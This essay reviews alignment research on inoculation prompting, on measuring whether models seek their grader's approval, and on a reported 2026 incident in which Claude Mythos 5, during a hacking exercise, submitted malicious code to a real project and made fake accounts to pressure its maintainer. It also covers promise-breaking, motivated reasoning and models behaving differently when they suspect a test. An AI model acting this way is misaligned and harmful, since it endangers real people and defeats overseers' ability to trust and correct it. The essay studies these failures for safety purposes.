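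Wichers et al. and Tan et al. (2025) developed this effect into a technique called inoculation prompting. If developers have to train on examples of bad behaviour, they rewrite the prompts to make the behaviour acceptable, for instance by asking for insecure code outright. Marks et al. compare this to a school play, where praise for playing a bully teaches a child to act without making the child a bully the way praise for real bullying would.

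On their account, inoculation prompting works by explaining away, since the request is enough to cause the flaw and so leaves less reason to suspect malice. To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose the Assistant could resemble three kinds of programmer.

| | Careful | Careless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial probability | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Chance of a flaw when nobody asks for one | 1% | 20% | 80% |
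| Chance of a flaw when the user asks for one | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| Probability after one unrequested flaw | 7% | 52% | 41% |
| Probability after one requested flaw | 70% | 25% | 5% |

An unrequested flaw raises the probability of malice from 5 to 41 percent, and a requested one leaves it almost unchanged.

One could object that this explanation is too flexible. Most insecure code comes from people who know little about security and mean no harm, so the persona selection model could have explained the result just as well if the trained models had become careless but remained kind. In the table, too, carelessness is the most probable explanation of a single flaw.

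Whether repeated flaws point to malice depends on how consistently each kind of programmer produces them. Every unrequested flaw multiplies the odds of malice over carelessness by 80/20, or 4, so the odds rise from 1 to 5 at the start to about 205 to 1 after five flaws. If careless programmers produced such flaws as regularly as malicious ones, no number of examples would raise the odds of malice. Whether the flaws in the training data look more like sabotage or ordinary sloppiness is debatable, so the result supports the theory less than it first seems to.

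In a related experiment, a model trained to use archaic names for birds then gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct for part of the nineteenth century. This result is harder to explain both ways, because few people today use such names and the examples therefore suggest a writer from that period.

The arithmetic also suggests that inoculation may be incomplete. In the table, a malicious programmer is slightly more likely than the others to comply with a request for insecure code. The difference hardly matters for one example, but after 100 requested flaws it would raise the probability of malice to 92 percent. Real training does not follow Bayes' rule this closely, and Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to say that training is simply a form of updating on evidence.

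Inoculation could also work without any inference about character. A model that has received a request for insecure code may already be likely to write some. Training changes a network in proportion to its errors, so it would change this model less. Alternatively, the model might learn a habit that depends on the request, and behave as before without one. Both explanations predict that an explicit request will limit the spread, as explaining away does, so the controls alone can't show which of the three is right. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes the technique as narrowing the gap between what developers intend and what training rewards, but notes that it can still lead to undesirable behaviour in new situations.

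There is some direct evidence that characters are involved in emergent misalignment itself. Wang and colleagues (2025) found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that became stronger after training of this kind. Misconduct increased when they artificially strengthened the pattern and decreased when they suppressed it. The same pattern appeared when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters. This suggests that training used something the network had already learned about bad people, though it does not show how an innocent request prevents this.

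If a model does learn a character from the acts it is trained on, developers have to consider what a desirable answer implies about the model's character as well as what it achieves. For example, a model can keep its instructions confidential by replying that it can't reveal them or by pretending that it has none. Marks and colleagues predict that rewarding the second reply will make the Assistant more willing to lie about other things.

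### Giving a model opposite beliefs about its grader

A model can learn a behaviour from training on descriptions of it, even without examples. Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many descriptions of Pangolin, an AI assistant that answers in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, use this effect to test why a model behaves as it does.

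In reinforcement learning, an automated process called a grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. One model might learn to do what its developers intend, while another learns to do whatever it believes the grader will reward. The two behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. More training of the same sort does not change this, because the second model also earns high scores. Højmark and colleagues therefore vary the model's beliefs about what the grader rewards, much as swapping bus routes would show whether a commuter cared about the bus or the destination.

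Researchers train two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards completing tasks by any means, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. In the other, these preferences are reversed. Both copies then face the same choice between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task. The researchers use training rather than stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve such statements or recognise the test.

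The models came from an early and a late stage of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Documents: grader rewards task completion | Documents: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

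The difference between the two copies' rates of promise-breaking is more informative than the separate rates. At the early stage, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking to well below its original level, perhaps because any document about promises makes honesty more prominent. That effect can't explain why the copies differ, since both were trained on documents about honesty.

The late model might simply have become more responsive to documents of every kind. To check this, Højmark and colleagues also used harmless preferences about programming style, such as double quotation marks, and compared different authorities across 14 coding tests. The model followed the grader's preference increasingly often as training went on when the documents described a conflict between the grader and someone else, but when the conflict was between two other authorities, the difference in how often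 it followed each one changed comparatively little or not at all.

Training a model specifically to cheat on tests strengthened the effect. In gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

These results are much better evidence about reasons than any number of kept promises. But they concern intermediate versions of o3, so they don't show how often the released model would act this way. Fine-tuning can also change more than the belief it targets, as the experiments on planetary orbits showed, although training both copies in matching ways reduces this problem. Reward-seeking may be what Doris calls a local trait. Højmark and colleagues treat it as a property of a model on a particular kind of task, since a model's reasoning might involve graders when it programs but not when it chats.

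The measure also does not show why a model seeks the grader's approval. A model might value the approval for its own sake, or might want it in order to avoid being modified and so protect some other goal. A model with either motive would follow the grader in the test, but one protecting another goal would have no reason to continue once the grader lost its power over it.

### Telling a model that its target is real

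A serious incident in July 2026 gave researchers a more practical reason to investigate a model's motives. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network, with access to the real internet. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, though no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

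Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", which suggests it may have attacked them only because it believed they were simulated parts of the exercise. If so, correcting that belief should have stopped the attack.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this by replaying the incident. During long tasks, a model periodically replaces its record of earlier work with a summary. They took the summary from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. They then let the model continue while another program simulated the responses to its actions, so nothing reached the internet. In separate runs, they asked the model about the maintainer instead.

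With about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. Yet even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in only 3 of 25 runs.

The explicit prohibition therefore mattered far more than the evidence that the target was real. This counts strongly against the innocent explanation, and fits a model that pursues its task until something clearly forbids a particular method. But the experiment changed what the model had read, and may not have changed what it believed while it worked. When Järviniemi and colleagues questioned Mythos 5 after each step of the replay, it increasingly answered that the maintainer was simulated, although it had received no good evidence for this. The mistaken belief might have returned as the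 task went on.

The researchers suspect that the task itself shaped the belief that the maintainer was simulated, which they call a form of "motivated reasoning". They listed 15 clearly invalid arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. In 90 percent of its answers, Mythos 5 cited as evidence of simulation a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project, though many human programmers use such assistants. It also argued that the exercise needed a solution, so the designers must have intended this one. All 15 arguments favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 used them more often than the other models, including less capable ones. Ordinary errors would be unlikely to favour the same conclusion so consistently.

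If that diagnosis is right, the model's stated belief came partly from its commitment to the task and was not the reason for the attack. An observer who took the belief at face value would judge the model confused when it was closer to reckless. But the evidence for the diagnosis comes from the models' own reasoning and answers, which Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge they have no sure way to verify. They also lack the details of Mythos 5's training that would show whether it rewarded such reasoning.

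Five other models also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 and slight or absent in the rest.

A larger test used 100 invented hacking exercises and eight models. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, though Astra usually wrote that the responses it received were fabricated. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never did so, which means that final step alone does not distinguish them. GPT-5.5 mostly gave practical obstacles as its reason for stopping, while Opus 5.5 mostly gave the limits of the task or the harm. If those were their real reasons, making an attack easier would be more likely to change GPT-5.5's behaviour than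 Opus 5.5's.

### When a model suspects a test

Opus 5.5's good record may be partly due to recognising that it was being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended, in only 2 percent of runs. Newer Claude models raised it much more often and attacked less. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better dispositions and how much from recognising the test.

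Good behaviour in a test that a model has recognised is weak evidence of good character, because a model with bad character might behave well there too, just as a dishonest customer might while being watched. If a model suspects a test nearly every time, testers also have little basis for comparing how it behaves with and without that suspicion, since the few cases where it doesn't suspect one may differ in other ways. Developers can instead monitor a model's actions and reasoning while it does real work, but UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

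A model can consider that it may be in a test without behaving better because of it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a measure that comes closer to capturing the effect on behaviour. Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for signs that awareness of a test had influenced a concrete choice, and found them in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36 percent for Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that these figures don't show how much the model's behaviour changed, or whether it became better or worse.

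If a model believes its surroundings are simulated, its harmful conduct can seem to reveal less about its character, because it may think that nobody will suffer. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to take such conduct seriously anyway. Mythos 5 mistakenly wrote that real people were simulated, and OpenAI found awareness of a simulation in 0.76 percent of its internal deployment traffic, even though the work was real.

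To measure how a model's suspicion of being tested affects its behaviour, researchers would have to vary that suspicion while keeping the task the same. Telling the model in the prompt that nobody is testing it may only make it more suspicious. Højmark and colleagues suggest that their method could be used for other dispositions that are hard to measure when a model is aware of being tested. Researchers could, for example, train one copy of a model on documents implying that a certain kind of task is always a test and another on documents implying that it never is, then compare what the two copies do.
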